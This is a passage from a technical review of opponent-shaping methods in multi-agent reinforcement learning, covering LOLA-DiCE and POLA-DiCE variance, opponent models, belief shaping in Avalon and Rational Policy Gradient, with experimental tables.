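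Limited memory forces a choice between more inner steps and larger batches. In Coin Game runs where agents had to model their opponents, Zhao and colleagues used four inner steps and tried a few settings with more. Learning did not become more consistent, and they suspected that smaller batches had made the estimates noisier. But going from four inner steps to eight at fixed memory roughly halves the batch, which raises the standard error by only about 40%. That could matter if learning was already close to failing. The extra steps might equally have added little benefit, or compounded the error in the simulated opponent.

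The memory limit also depends on how the program computes the derivative. Let $g_n$ be the opponent's gradient estimate from episode $n$ of the inner batch, and let $v$ be the derivative of the shaper's objective with respect to the opponent's new parameters. With one inner step and $N$ episodes, the shaping term in LOLA-DiCE is

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_1\big(v^{\top}g_n\big)$$

This is a sum over episodes, so a program can compute $v$ first, then go through the stored episodes in small groups, freeing the memory after each group. For several inner steps, it can start from the last step and work backwards, adding $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_n\nabla_2(v^{\top}g_n)$ to $v$ before moving to the previous step. The result is the same apart from rounding, but it takes more computation. Larger batches would then be limited mainly by time, and one seed already takes a day.

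The second observation is that agents learned to reciprocate significantly less consistently when Zhao and colleagues tried to save data by training repeatedly on one batch of episodes in the outer steps. Reuse makes noise more harmful because 200 steps on one batch all follow the same random errors, while errors from fresh batches partly cancel. It also introduces bias, because their formula multiplies each action's score by the ratio of its new probability to its old one but doesn't correct for how the changed policies alter which states the players reach. The estimates therefore drift away from the true derivatives as the policy changes. Either problem could have caused the decline.

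POLA-DiCE's success may be partly due to noise reduction. The real opponent's parameters stay fixed during its 200 outer steps, and each step uses new episodes, so random errors can average out before the opponent changes. A LOLA-DiCE agent takes only one noisy step before its opponent changes. Comparing the two methods therefore varies both the penalties and the amount of averaging.

*LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that variance matters in this game. Its method doesn't differentiate through learning steps, and instead shapes the opponent through estimates of the opponent's return for each action. Aghajohari and colleagues report that plain score-function estimates of how the shaper affects those returns performed poorly because of their high variance, so they used Loaded DiCE with earlier actions discounted by 0.9 per step. If first derivatives of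 the opponent's returns were too noisy, the mixed second derivatives in LOLA-DiCE are likely to be noisier. Zhao and colleagues describe no such discount in their version of Loaded DiCE, so whether it would make LOLA-DiCE work in the Coin Game is an open question.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

The existing experiments differ in several ways at once. Agents trained with exact derivatives had one round of memory and either a table or a small network, while those trained with sampled derivatives had recurrent networks and the whole history. An experiment using sampled derivatives with the same network as in the exact test would provide the missing comparison.

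One could run LOLA-DiCE with a neural-network policy on the prisoner's dilemma, with one round of memory and the usual payoffs, using batches of 64, 2,000 and 100,000 episodes and keeping the number of updates, step sizes and starting weights the same. Exact LOLA would give the result for an unlimited batch. Any gap between the sampled runs and exact LOLA with the same network would measure the harm from noise, and the gap between exact LOLA with a network and with a table would measure the harm from parameterisation. Running POLA-DiCE alongside would show whether its penalties also make an agent less sensitive to noise.

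The Coin Game has no exact version to compare against, but LOLA-DiCE could run there with 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 episodes per batch. Each increase would cut the standard error about threefold. If agents still defected at the largest batch, noise in the derivatives would probably not be the main cause. A third comparison could give LOLA-DiCE 200 outer steps without penalties against a fixed opponent, which would separate the effect of POLA's averaging from that of its penalties.

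### Larger grids and later tests

Aghajohari and colleagues tested POLA and LOQA on Coin Game grids from 3×3 to 7×7, with three seeds per size. They multiplied each agent's average reward by the longest distance to a coin to make scores comparable across grids. To pass their strongest threshold, agents had to score at least 0.2 against each other and at least −0.2 against a constant defector. On the 3×3 grid, a score of 0.2 equals 0.1 points per step, compared with about 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. All POLA runs failed this threshold on grids larger than 3×3. All LOQA runs passed it on grids up to 6×6, and two of three passed at 7×7.

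The researchers attribute LOQA's advantage partly to lower variance, because it has no second-order gradient, and partly to using less time and memory. But larger grids also make retaliation harder to discover. A player whose coin has been stolen must walk further to steal one back, and random moves rarely produce that sequence. When a batch contains too few examples of retaliation, even an unbiased estimator has little data on its effects, so the effects of poor exploration and estimator noise are hard to separate here.

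POLA's settings may also have been wrong for the larger grids. Aghajohari and colleagues used its published 3×3 settings at every grid size and stopped after 10 hours. They also reused LOQA's 3×3 settings, but raised its batch size to 2,048 to reduce variance. The test shows that POLA does not transfer to larger grids without retuning, but not how much of the failure is due to noise.

Some researchers doubt that the Coin Game is a good test of shaping. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) trained several shapers against naive learners. A shaper with no memory earned 5.44 points per episode while its opponent lost 4.17. Their own method, which remembers earlier episodes, earned only 4.63. Exploiting a naive learner in this game evidently doesn't require remembering what the other player did, although sustaining cooperation does. A high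 score against naive learners is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity. Khan and colleagues moved to games with about 30 times as many states and trained their shaper by evolutionary search.

Later work has continued in that direction. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) rejects LOLA for language models, arguing that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. This holds only if a program builds the full mixed matrix instead of using a Hessian-vector product. For a language model, the bigger obstacles are probably the memory needed for recorded learning steps and the number of episodes required. The paper uses Advantage Alignment, which reweights ordinary policy gradients with both players' advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) recommends the same method for settings with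 continuous actions, partial observability and more than two agents.

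## Estimating the opponent's policy when its parameters are hidden

LOLA-DiCE and POLA-DiCE simulate the opponent's learning from its current parameters, which an agent facing a real competitor would rarely have. The agent usually sees only the opponent's actions. It can fit a policy, called an *opponent model*, to those actions and use the fitted parameters in the shaping update. Foerster and colleagues proposed this in the original LOLA paper, where using an opponent model made their agents noticeably less cooperative.

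### Fitting the model

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed actions most probable:

$$\hat\theta^2 = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \sum_t \log\pi_{\theta}(a^2_t\mid s_t)$$

With one parameter per state, the fitted probability of cooperation is the fraction of visits to that state on which the opponent cooperated, so 60 cooperations in 100 visits give 0.6. For a neural network, the program trains the model as a classifier, using each observed action as the label for its state.

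The opponent keeps learning, so the shaper must keep refitting. Zhao and colleagues repeat the following loop:

1. Play real episodes with both policies held fixed, and record the opponent's actions.
2. Continue training the previous opponent model on the new actions.
3. Put the model in the opponent's place in a simulator, and compute the LOLA-DiCE or POLA-DiCE update there.
4. Update the shaper's real policy, while the opponent updates its own.

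The model supplies the opponent's policy, but a shaper needs more than that. Zhao and colleagues let each agent see the other's rewards and learn the other's value function from them. The shaper also needs to see whatever the opponent's actions depend on, which is easy when the whole board is visible. Even then, the shaper must assume a learning rule and step size for the opponent. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (2021) points out that Meta-MAPG, a meta-learning method with a LOLA-like term, requires all opponents to use the same learning algorithm.

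### Noise in the fit

Sampling error in a fitted policy affects every derivative computed from that policy. In the two-round game, the opponent's gradient, the mixed derivative and the shaper's $\nabla_2V^1$ are all proportional to $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the opponent's probability of opening with cooperation. If the true value of $q$ is one half and the shaper estimates it from 10 observed openings, the estimate of $q(1-q)$ is 10% too low on average. The shaping term multiplies two of these quantities, so it is 17% too low on average. With 100 openings, the shaping term is 2% too low on average.

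Small samples can also remove the shaping signal. If the opponent cooperates 90% of the time in some state, it has a 35% chance of cooperating on all 10 observed visits. The fitted probability is then 1, where the logistic function is flat, so the model predicts that the opponent cannot learn in that state.

Simulating more episodes does not correct errors in the opponent model, because every episode uses the same model. POLA-DiCE's 200 outer steps average out the randomness of simulated play, but they all use one fitted opponent.

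A shaper without a simulator has a worse problem, because it must evaluate the model's scores on the real opponent's actions, and those scores average zero only if the model is exactly right. For the two coin-flippers in the 150-round prisoner's dilemma, the true mixed derivative is zero, but if the model puts the opponent's probability at 0.51 instead of 0.50, the LOLA-PG formula returns −3.1 on average. That error is about as large as the real signal of 3.0 in the cut-down prisoner's dilemma at the same settings. Fitting the model to convergence on the same episodes avoids most of the error, because maximum likelihood makes the scores on its own training data sum to zero. LOLA-DiCE avoids it by simulating an opponent that follows the fitted policy.

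### Lag behind a learning opponent

Older data reduce noise in the estimate but come from a policy that the opponent no longer follows. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls this *policy drift* and lists it as one of two main difficulties in inferring an opponent's policy. The other is that the opponent may be modelling the agent at the same time. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (2020) points out that earlier methods refitted their models after detecting a change and relied on the opponent staying fixed during the refitting.

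Suppose the opponent's probability of cooperating in some state starts near one half and falls by 0.01 at each update, and the shaper sees 100 visits to that state between updates. A model fitted only to the latest data has a typical error of 0.05, all from sampling noise. Averaging over the last five updates reduces the error to 0.03. Averaging over the last 20 raises it to almost 0.10, nearly all from lag. The best number of updates to average over depends on how fast the opponent is learning, which the shaper is trying to change.

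Lag is especially awkward for shaping because LOLA estimates how the opponent's next step will depend on the shaper's policy, but a lagging model gives that estimate for a step the opponent has already taken.

Collecting more episodes between updates reduces both errors, provided that the opponent does not change its policy during collection. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, both agents hold their policies fixed while they collect data, but an opponent outside a laboratory may not.

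### Different parameters, same behaviour

Observed actions show how the opponent behaves but not which parameters produce that behaviour. LOLA needs the parameters because it predicts the opponent's gradient step, which depends on them.

Suppose the opponent's true parameters are $\theta^2$ and the shaper's model stores different numbers $\phi$, with $\theta^2 = Q\phi$ for some invertible matrix $Q$. Both describe the same policy. By the chain rule, a gradient step of size $\eta$ on $\phi$ moves $\theta^2$ by $\eta\,QQ^{\top}\nabla_2V^2$ instead of $\eta\,\nabla_2V^2$. LOLA's shaping term becomes

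$$\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2)\,QQ^{\top}\,\nabla_2V^1$$

Foerster and colleagues use permuted weights to illustrate why a model cannot recover the opponent's exact parameters. If two hidden units of a network swap places, along with all their connections, the network behaves as before. But this particular ambiguity does not change the LOLA update, because $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity matrix for a permutation.

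Rescaling the weights in a model of the opponent can change how fast the model predicts the opponent will learn, even when the modelled policy stays the same. Many networks use units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 3 and dividing the weights out of it by 3 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Take a unit with one incoming weight $w$ and one outgoing weight $u$, so that only the product $uw$ matters. A small gradient step on both weights changes the product in proportion to $u^2+w^2$, which is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 9.1 when they are 3 and ⅓. The rescaled model therefore predicts that the opponent will learn about 4.6 times as fast through this unit.

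Zhao and colleagues tested this ambiguity in the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory, using exact derivatives and the usual payoffs. They assumed unlimited data, so each model matched the opponent's policy perfectly. The agents had one parameter per state. Only the model's parameterisation varied: one parameter per state, a neural network, or a linear transformation of the per-state parameters. In the transformed model, raising the parameter for mutual defection also lowered cooperation in the other four states.

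The transformation badly distorts the predicted step. If the opponent's true gradient were −1 in every state, an ordinary step of size $\eta$ would lower every parameter by $\eta$. The transformed model instead predicts that the parameter for the state after mutual defection rises by $7\eta$ and that every other parameter falls by $15\eta$.

These are the average probabilities of cooperation that the agents learned:

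| Method and opponent model | Opening | After mutual cooperation | After exploiting the opponent | After being exploited | After mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, one parameter per state | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, transformed | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| POLA, one parameter per state | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
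| POLA, neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| POLA, transformed | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

LOLA learned a policy very close to tit-for-tat with two of the models and mostly defected with the transformed one. There was no noise to explain the difference. POLA, which penalises changes in the policy instead of the parameters, learned to reciprocate with all three. It took 100 to 200 inner steps here and only one outer step, because the opponent model matters in the inner steps.

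LOLA had no trouble in the neural-network row, which is the most relevant to practice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the opponent's simulated step usually points towards defection in every state, so the opponent's parameterisation matters less than the shaper's. The experiment shows that ambiguity alone can make LOLA fail, but it failed with a model that the researchers had built for that purpose. Larger networks might still cause problems that this small one did not.

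POLA's update doesn't depend on how the opponent model is parameterised, but it can still be wrong about a real opponent. An opponent that takes ordinary gradient steps moves according to its own hidden parameters, so two opponents that behave identically today can behave differently after one update from the same data. Since their current behaviour is the same, POLA makes the same prediction for both, and that prediction may be wrong for either.

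### Results with fitted opponents

In the 2017 Coin Game experiments, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they knew each other's parameters, but only about 60% were when they used opponent models. This lowered the pair's joint score from 0.6 points per coin to 0.2, and learning was less stable over the 10 runs. Foerster and colleagues attribute the decline to errors in the fitted parameters, which add variance and bias to the gradients. They fitted the models incrementally to the most recent data, so noise, lag and ambiguity could all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

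Kim and colleagues also found that, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Meta-MAPG earned less with fitted opponent parameters than with the true ones, but still more than Meta-PG, which does not try to influence the opponent's learning. Meta-MAPG needs the opponent's parameters only while it trains its starting policy. Afterwards, the agent adapts to new opponents using only its own observations and rewards.

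The 2022 results were much better. In the full-history prisoner's dilemma, POLA-DiCE agents with opponent models behaved much like those with direct access to the opponent's policy parameters. In the Coin Game they reciprocated slightly less than agents with direct access, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to noise in the opponent models.

Between POLA updates, the agents played 200 batches of 2,000 real episodes just to fit their opponent models. These 400,000 episodes contain 20 million actions by each player and are a hundred times the 4,000 episodes in a LOLA batch in 2017. Noise and lag should be small with this much data from fixed policies, although a recurrent network reads whole histories, and most long histories are rare even in a sample this large.

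When Zhao and colleagues added opponent models to POLA in the Coin Game, they also changed its settings. They used four inner steps instead of two, doubled the penalty on the simulated opponent and halved its step size, to make the update depend less on the model's parameterisation. They report no LOLA-DiCE agents with opponent models in these two games. LOLA-DiCE already failed there with direct access, so better models alone would probably not have made it work. The improvement since 2017 could come from POLA, the extra data, or both.

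### Learning the opponent's step from its behaviour

If the opponent's rewards are hidden too, the shaper cannot compute the opponent's gradient even from a perfect model of its policy. Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020), in *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, studied games where payoffs have two components. Both players know the payoffs, but neither knows how the other combines the two components into a single utility. In their experiments, one player maximises the sum of the squares of its two average payoffs, and the other maximises the product.

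Their method estimates the opponent's gradient from how its behaviour changes. The shaper counts the opponent's actions over 100 rounds with fixed policies, fits a policy, and repeats this after the opponent's next update. The difference between successive fits gives an estimate of the gradient:

$$\hat g_t = \frac{\hat\theta^2_{t+1}-\hat\theta^2_t}{\eta}$$

The shaper then fits a *Gaussian process*, a regression method that works well with few data points, to predict this gradient from both players' parameters. It uses at most the last 50 observations. The regression is a smooth function of the shaper's parameters, so differentiating it estimates the mixed second derivative without multiplying scores. The shaper needs DiCE only for its own return.

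This means the shaper does not need to know the opponent's rewards or learning rule. The assumed step size also matters little, because the program divides by $\eta$ when it builds the training data and multiplies by $\eta$ when it predicts the next step.

The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy. When the opponent cooperates about half the time, 100 observations give its logistic parameter a standard error of 0.2. The difference between two such fits has a standard error of 0.28, and dividing by the step size of 0.2 that Rădulescu and colleagues used raises this to 1.4. The regression must estimate the opponent's gradient, and how that gradient varies with the shaper's policy, from at most 50 data points this noisy.

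Rădulescu and colleagues ran 30 trials of 3,000 episodes in each of five games. They conclude that in games with equilibria, modelling the opponent can make agents more likely to reach one, or to reach a better one. In games without an equilibrium, agents that also modelled the opponent's learning still settled on behaviour close to an equilibrium. But these games have no states and only two or three actions, so a policy is just a few numbers. Fifty observations would not be enough to work out how thousands of network weights affect each other, and the weights could not be uniquely determined anyway.

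*Model-Based Opponent Modeling* handles unknown learning rules by using a model of the environment to simulate several ways the opponent might improve, then weighting the simulated policies by how well they match the opponent's real behaviour. The agent uses these weighted policies to adapt to the opponent, without trying to shape its learning.

### Shaping beliefs instead of parameters

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, published in 2026, shapes the opponent's beliefs, which are smaller than its parameters, and so avoids fitting those parameters. It applies to games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, where two spies try to sabotage missions while three loyal players try to identify them. The other players form beliefs about the shaper's role from its actions, and the shaper differentiates through the changes in those beliefs.

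Let $b_t^z$ be the probability that an observer gives to the shaper having role $z$ after $t$ actions. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the probability that a player with role $z$ would take the observed action, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In logarithms, this is

$$b_{t+1} = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell_t + \log b_t), \qquad \ell^z_t = \log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,z)$$

where $o_t$ is what the observer thinks the shaper can see, and softmax exponentiates each entry and divides by the total. Suppose an observer thinks a player equally likely to be a spy or loyal, and the player approves a team that spies approve with probability 0.8 and loyal players with probability 0.4. The observer's belief in "spy" rises to 0.67. Had spies approved such teams with probability 0.6, it would have risen only to 0.6. The shaper can compute this sensitivity from the first derivatives of its own log-probabilities.

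The method chains $k$ of these updates and feeds the final beliefs of all observers into a learned value function, which predicts the shaper's future reward. Differentiating that prediction with respect to $\theta$ gives a correction that the method adds to PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The reward has no explicit term for deception or openness, so the agent can learn to hide its role from enemies and reveal it to allies.

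The method makes strong assumptions of its own:

- Observers act on their beliefs about the role, and their response to each role does not depend on the shaper's parameters.
- The likelihoods come from the shaper's *current* policy. The derivative therefore treats observers as knowing immediately how the shaper's policy has changed. An observer that still expects the old behaviour would draw the same conclusion from a given action as before.
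- The shaper must estimate what each observer thinks it can see. It either uses its own observation for everyone or trains a predictor, and training the predictor requires the observers' private observations.

The paper describes the Bayesian belief as a stand-in that need not match what observers actually compute. It proves that if each log-likelihood is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the belief's total error across roles after $k$ updates is at most $2k\varepsilon$. The bound on the gradient's error grows with $k^2\varepsilon$ and becomes very large when an observer is nearly certain of the role.

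The experiments compare the method with plain PPO and with Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), an earlier method that rewards the agent for misleading observers at every step. Rescue-the-General is a larger grid game in which one side tries to kill a general and the other to rescue him. The Coin Game here is a four-player variant with a hidden role. The table gives averages with standard errors:

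| Game | PPO | BBM | Belief shaping, $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon, win rate, shaper's own view | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.413 ± 0.039 |
| Avalon, win rate, estimated views | – | – | 0.557 ± 0.048 | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – |
| Rescue-the-General, win rate | 0.101 ± 0.042 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
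| Coin Game, return | −4.96 ± 0.15 | −5.31 ± 0.29 | −5.00 ± 0.25 | −5.01 ± 0.20 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |

Only the Avalon result with estimated views is convincing. It used only three random seeds, but the worst of them (0.49) beat PPO's best (0.40). In the other two games, the best setting's advantage over PPO is smaller than its standard error. The collapse at $k=5$ in Rescue-the-General fits the prediction that errors compound over longer chains. The best Avalon result used a single belief update, so looking further ahead does not explain its improvement over PPO.

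The paper leaves out LOLA and other parameter-shaping methods as too computationally demanding for these games, so it doesn't show that belief shaping works better than parameter shaping. LOLA changes what an opponent learns from one update to the next, whereas belief shaping changes what the opponent infers within an episode. All the opponents trained alongside the shaper, so the paper doesn't establish whether the learned strategies would work on other opponents.

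## Rational Policy Gradient, a 2025 method built on Loaded DiCE

When one designer trains every agent, a shaper doesn't have to guess the other agents' parameters. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses opponent shaping in this setting to train cooperative agents that can work with unfamiliar partners. Its method, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), keeps the second derivative and estimates it with Loaded DiCE.

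### Why adversaries sabotage cooperative games

One way to make an agent robust is to train an adversary to find its weaknesses, then train the agent to fix them. Self-play does this automatically in zero-sum games, because each player gains from the other's mistakes. In a cooperative game the players share a reward, so agents that train together avoid each other's weak points and may fail with other partners. Rewarding an adversary for lowering the agent's score doesn't help either, because the adversary can just refuse to cooperate, which Lauffer and colleagues call *self-sabotage*.

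They illustrate it with a one-move game, whose payoffs appear in an earlier draft. The victim picks a row, the adversary picks a column, and both receive the number shown:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the victim's payoff always plays E. The victim then gets −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

The proposed remedy requires the adversary to be *rational*: its policy must be a best response to at least one policy its partner could play. C is the best response to A, and D to B, but E is never a best response. A rational adversary can still play D to punish a victim that always plays A. The victim's safest policy is to mix A and B equally, which guarantees an average of ½.

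This definition still allows sabotage in many longer games, because a partner can make every reward impossible, for instance by never passing on the ingredients the other cook needs. Every policy scores zero with such a partner, so every policy, including sabotage, is technically a best response to it. RPG's protection against sabotage must therefore come mostly from how its agents learn.

### The two updates

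RPG pairs each agent that has an adversarial objective with a second agent, called a *manipulator*. The original agent, called a *base agent*, trains with its manipulator and only tries to maximise its own return. The manipulator pursues the adversarial objective, but it doesn't play in the games that determine whether the objective is met. It can only influence what the base agent learns. After training, the designer keeps only the base agents.

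Write $\theta^B$ and $\theta^M$ for the parameters of a base agent and its manipulator, $U$ for the base agent's expected return when the two play together, and $O$ for the adversarial objective. The base agent takes ordinary gradient steps, and the manipulator differentiates through such a step:

$$\theta^{B\prime} = \theta^B + \eta\,\nabla_B U(\theta^B,\theta^M), \qquad \theta^M \leftarrow \theta^M + \delta\,\nabla_M O(\theta^{B\prime})$$

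Since $O$ depends on the manipulator only through $\theta^{B\prime}$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_M O(\theta^{B\prime}) = \eta\,\big(\nabla_M\nabla_B U(\theta^B,\theta^M)\big)\,\nabla_B O(\theta^{B\prime})$$

This is LOLA's shaping term without the naive gradient that normally accompanies it. A LOLA agent can still learn something from its own rewards when its second derivative is useless, but a manipulator gets information about its objective only through the second derivative.

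In the one-move game, let the manipulator play B with probability $m$. The adversary's base agent then earns $1-m$ from C, $m$ from D and −1 from E, so no choice of $m$ can teach it to play E. Suppose it has stopped playing E and plays D with probability $d$. The derivative of its payoff with respect to $d$ is $2m-1$, so the mixed second derivative in $d$ and $m$ is 2. If the victim plays B with probability $v$, raising $d$ lowers the victim's payoff at a rate of $1-2v$, so the manipulator's gradient is $2\eta(1-2v)$. Against a victim that mostly plays A, the manipulator learns to play B, which teaches the base agent to play D.

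### How Loaded DiCE preserves the manipulator's influence

With an ordinary surrogate loss, the mixed derivative would be zero, so a manipulator would receive no gradient from its objective. Loaded DiCE avoids this by including both the manipulator's and the base agent's actions in the MagicBox terms that multiply the advantages.

The paper's notation is unclear about where this happens. Its pseudocode uses an ordinary loss for the simulated learning steps and DiCE only for the manipulator's own step. Differentiating directly through this would give a gradient of zero. But according to the accompanying text, MagicBox covers the actions the base agent and manipulator take during the simulated steps. The natural reading is that these steps use DiCE too, as in LOLA-DiCE. The program might instead multiply later rewards by the manipulator's earlier scores, like the extra score term that Al-Shedivat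 and colleagues derived for meta-learning. Both methods would preserve the manipulator's influence, but with different amounts of noise.

The resulting gradients are unbiased only under ideal conditions, though Lauffer and colleagues describe them as unbiased. They use learned critics and, in the larger games, a discount of $\lambda = 0.99$ on earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues showed that both can bias higher derivatives. The discount is mild, since a link between actions 50 steps apart keeps 61% of its strength.

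Differentiating through the base agent's update also restricts the choice of learning algorithm. The researchers considered PPO but worried that its clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy, would interfere with the higher-order gradients, so they used a simpler actor-critic method that makes one update per batch. The base agent's optimiser must also be differentiable, and both plain gradient ascent and Adam worked.

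### Games and settings

Besides matrix games, the experiments use three cooperative environments:

- In STORM, a grid game, two agents collect red and green coins and then meet. Each earns 1 point if coins drawn at random from their collections match in colour.
- In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver dishes in kitchens with various layouts.
- In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and exchange a limited number of hints. The experiments use three or four colours and ranks instead of the usual five.

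| Setting | Matrix games | STORM | Overcooked | Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | 64×64 | 64×64 | 64×64 | 512×512 |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 | 512 | 128 |
| Base agent's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| Its rate in simulated steps | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| Manipulator's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.0025 |
| Loaded DiCE $\lambda$ | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

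Each run used a single GPU and took between a minute and 24 hours. *Adversarial diversity*, which trains several policies to be incompatible with each other, took about twice as long as ordinary training because it doubles the number of agents. Adding manipulators roughly tripled that time.

Lauffer and colleagues varied the number of look-ahead steps only in matrix games, and did not report how many they used in the other three environments. In their draft, they compared one to four steps in the one-move game above. Longer look-ahead stabilised learning, and the victim settled on an equal mix of A and B. In rock-paper-scissors, the players stopped cycling when the look-ahead exceeded about eight steps. This ablation provides little evidence about noise, because the cycles would occur even with exact derivatives and a one-move game has no long score sums.

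### Evidence that the manipulators work

Adversarial diversity rewards policies for scoring well in *self-play*, with a copy of themselves, and badly in *cross-play*, with each other. This can favour sabotage. In one matrix game, sabotage lowers the self-play score from 1 to 0.9 and the cross-play score from 0 to −1. The objective subtracts a quarter of the cross-play score from the self-play score, so it equals 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 with sabotage and 1 without. But each sabotaging move has an alternative that scores higher whatever the partner does, so a base agent that maximises its own return doesn't learn to sabotage.

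STORM provides the clearest evidence of shaping in a larger game. Two manipulators led their base agents to specialise in different colours, and the cross-play score fell but stayed above zero because mismatched agents detected the mismatch and fetched a matching coin. CoMeDi, an earlier method designed to prevent sabotage, reduced the cross-play score to zero.

The Overcooked results are harder to interpret. In the smallest kitchen, ordinary adversarial diversity scored 240 in self-play but only 1.25 in cross-play, because agents blocked the plate dispenser when paired with the wrong partner. CoMeDi scored 220 and 2, and the RPG version scored 240 in both. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little genuine diversity.

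The paper's attack on a self-play agent suggests that the same kitchen does allow incompatible strategies that aren't sabotage. The victim relied on its partner moving around it clockwise, and RPG found an adversary that moved counterclockwise. Together they scored 4.6, compared with the victim's 240 in self-play. According to the draft, the attack succeeded with only two of five random seeds, and the other successful run scored 15.1. The diversity agents may have learned to handle both directions, or their manipulators may have had little effect. If the manipulators' gradients had been pure noise, the base agents could still have learned to cook well together and scored 240 in cross-play.

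To test robustness more broadly, the researchers trained five seeds of each method and paired the resulting agents. According to the project's website, the RPG version of adversarial diversity did better than self-play and ordinary adversarial diversity in all four Overcooked kitchens tested, and was comparable or better in Hanabi. The manipulators may not account for all of the improvement, because RPG also trains base agents with each other to keep them from meeting unfamiliar behaviour in evaluation. This practice had a weight of only 0.1 in these two games, but it could itself improve cross-play.

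Another experiment tested two attacks on fixed victims in a version of STORM where agents can't see each other. AP-RPG minimises the victim's reward. PAIRED-A-RPG also trains a new partner for the adversary, and maximises *regret*, the gap between that partner's reward and the victim's.

| Victim's training method | Reward in training | Reward under direct attack | Reward under regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|
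| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training with RPG | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The regret attack cut the self-play victim's reward to 0.16 by exploiting a weakness that the direct attack almost completely missed. Both attacks use the same estimator, so noise alone can't explain the miss, although noise would hide a weaker learning signal more easily. Adversarial diversity with RPG, the project's main method for training robust agents, was barely more robust than self-play here. Without RPG, adversarial and regret-based training collapsed into sabotage.

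### Why a designer's own agents are easier to shape

RPG needs the same information about the other agent as LOLA does, but the designer already has it and needs it only during training. The designer doesn't have to fit an opponent model, which avoids the errors from limited data, lag and ambiguous parameters. The designer can also run as many simulated games as the computing budget allows.

RPG's base agents are naive learners by design, so a manipulator never shapes an agent that is also shaping it. RPG also updates the manipulator before the base agent takes its real step, so the base agent learns from the manipulator's new policy, as in the simulated step, whereas two independent LOLA agents that update at the same time each learn from the other's old policy.

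Control over learning rates may matter most. In STORM, the manipulator's rate is 80 times the base agent's. Adam makes steps of roughly the size of the learning rate, so over 80 updates a consistent push would move a manipulator's parameter by about 0.64, while pure noise would move it by about 0.07. The base agent's parameters would move by at most about 0.008 in that time. Errors in the shaping gradient can therefore average out before the base agent changes much, as they can during POLA-DiCE's 200 outer steps. An independent rival has no reason to learn slowly for the shaper's convenience. (Hanabi doesn't fit this explanation, since the manipulator there learns at half the base agent's rate.)

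The designer can also raise the learning rate in the simulated steps, as Lauffer and colleagues do to look further ahead without simulating more steps. Keeping the chain of learning steps short also helps avoid exploding gradients, which Lee and colleagues warn can occur in long chains. However, larger simulated steps magnify the noise in the base agent's predicted parameters.

### Noise and usable scale

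Lauffer and colleagues list high variance among RPG's limitations and say they needed large batches to stabilise learning. If their batch sizes count episodes, 128 to 512 is still well below the 2,000 that Zhao and colleagues used for LOLA-DiCE and POLA-DiCE. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that recent work by Engstrom and colleagues on more stable meta-gradients could help. They add in the draft that bad settings could make a manipulator's policy collapse, leaving it with very little reward. There is also no proof that RPG converges to rational policies.

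These results extend the range of problems where Loaded DiCE has been useful. STORM and Overcooked are more complex than the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the manipulators found strategies there that ordinary self-play had missed. The Hanabi networks have about 260,000 weights between their two hidden layers alone, but the high cross-play scores in Hanabi don't show that the shaping gradient caused them. The Hanabi policies also had no memory, unlike the recurrent policies in the Coin Game.

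All three larger environments are fully cooperative. Lauffer and colleagues include some mixed-motive matrix games, but they don't test whether the estimator can sustain cooperation between selfish agents in a large social dilemma. They also don't measure the variance of the manipulators' gradients or report how results change with batch size or $\lambda$. An ablation that set the manipulators' shaping gradient to zero but kept the practice between base agents would show how much of the cross-play improvement comes from the second derivative.

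## Shaping methods that avoid second derivatives of the return

Rational Policy Gradient keeps the mixed second derivative and tries to manage its noise. Other methods remove this derivative. They replace differentiation through the opponent's gradient step with a different account of how the opponent responds to the shaper, one that needs only first derivatives.

### LOQA and the opponent's action values

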